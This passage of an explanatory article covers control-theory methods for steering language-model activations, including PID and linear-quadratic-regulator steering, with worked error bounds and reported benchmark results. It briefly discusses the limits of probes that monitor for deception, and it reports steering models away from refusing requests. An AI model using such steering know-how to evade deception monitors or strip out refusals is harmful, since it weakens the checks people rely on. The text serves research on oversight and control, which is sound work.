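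A common substitute is a probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise deception from activations. One can certify that small changes to the activations won't change the probe's decision, but if the probe misses a kind of deception, it will still miss it after those changes.

Narrower properties are easier to define. A bank could require that an agent never transfer more than £100 without approval. An ordinary program can check that rule before each transfer, so the bank doesn't need a proof about the agent's activations. A certificate would be most valuable for properties that no program can check from the output, but those properties usually lack a precise definition. Physical stability is an exception. It has a precise definition, but it concerns the machine's whole future motion, so a filter on single commands can't enforce it directly.

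### Treating layers as time steps

A different use of control theory treats each layer of a network as a moment in time. Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep learning from a control vantage point* that a layer which adds a small update to its input resembles one step in the numerical solution of a differential equation. The weights then act as the control signal. The paper describes training as an open-loop design problem, meaning the control signal doesn't respond to the system's state as the system runs.

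Activation steering can add such a response by applying a correction u(k) at layer k to move the activation towards a target. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that several existing steering methods are forms of proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the current error. The paper defines the error e(k) as the average activation on prompts with the desired quality minus the average on prompts without it.

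Proportional control usually leaves some error behind. In the temperature example, a constant disturbance of 1 makes the deviation settle at 10. If a controller subtracts 0.4 times the deviation at each step, the system becomes x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 1 and the deviation settles at 2. It can't settle at zero, because the correction would then be zero too. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a PID controller, which adds an integral term for the accumulated error and a derivative term for its rate of change:

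u(k) = K_p e(k) + K_i (e(1) + … + e(k)) + K_d (e(k) − e(k−1)).

The integral term keeps growing until the error is gone, and the derivative term reduces overshoot. In a 150-layer model with random weights, the proportional controller left a lasting error, while the PID controller brought it close to zero.

The stability result for proportional steering covers the average difference between two sets of prompts, so the error for an individual prompt can be much larger. The result also describes where the error eventually settles, but in Qwen2.5-3B, another of the models tested, the error has only 36 layers in which to settle.

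### Steering with a linear model of each layer

Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, object that PID steering calculates its corrections beforehand, which in effect makes it open-loop. Their own method measures the current activation at every layer. It uses the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that balances the remaining error against the size of the corrections. For each layer, they compute the Jacobian at a typical activation and use these matrices to calculate a feedback matrix K(k). The correction to an activation z is

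u(k) = (target − vᵀz) · K(k)v,

where v is the unit direction associated with the desired quality at that layer, and vᵀz measures how strongly the activation expresses it.

The method reuses the same feedback matrices for every prompt, which makes sense only if each layer's Jacobian changes little between prompts. A test of this assumption compared 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the score reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and was lower in the middle. For prompts about the same concept, it was around 0.5 in the middle layers.

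This is fairly weak evidence of linearity, because the score compares only the main directions in which a Jacobian produces output. The matrices [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 1], [0, 0]] would get a perfect score of 1 because both produce output only in the first entry, even though they respond to different entries of the input. The sharp boundaries between stable regions also suggest that a linear approximation can fail for large moves.

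Skifstad and colleagues allow for such failures in a bound on the tracking error, the distance between the steered activation and a reference path through the layers. Suppose each steered layer halves the error, while the linear approximation adds at most 0.05 times the error squared. An error of 4 then shrinks to at most 2.8 after one layer and 1.8 after two. For an error of 20, the bound grows to 30 after one layer and 60 after two. In this example the guarantee is useful only for errors below 10. The full bound also includes the mismatch between the reference path and the path the network would naturally follow.

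The bound was checked using an estimate of the squared term's size from sampled runs of Gemma-2-2B. It held at every layer in ten runs, but an untested prompt could have a larger squared term, so the result isn't a certificate. The analysis also covers only the last token in one forward pass, and the planning doesn't account for generated text being fed back into the model.

The method reduced the share of toxic continuations from 5.14% to 0.12% in Llama-3-8B without lowering the model's score on a general-knowledge test. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised the share of truthful answers from 55% to 81%, but the general-knowledge score fell from 79% to 72%.

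But reaching the target activation doesn't guarantee the intended behavior. When Skifstad and colleagues steered models away from refusing requests, refusals almost disappeared, but the models often failed to do what the prompt asked.

This is possible because the target fixes only one number, vᵀz. If v = (1, 0), the activations (3, 5) and (3, −5) both have a score of 3, but later layers may treat them very differently. To turn a bound on tracking error into a guarantee about behavior, someone would have to prove that the model behaves as intended at every activation the bound permits.
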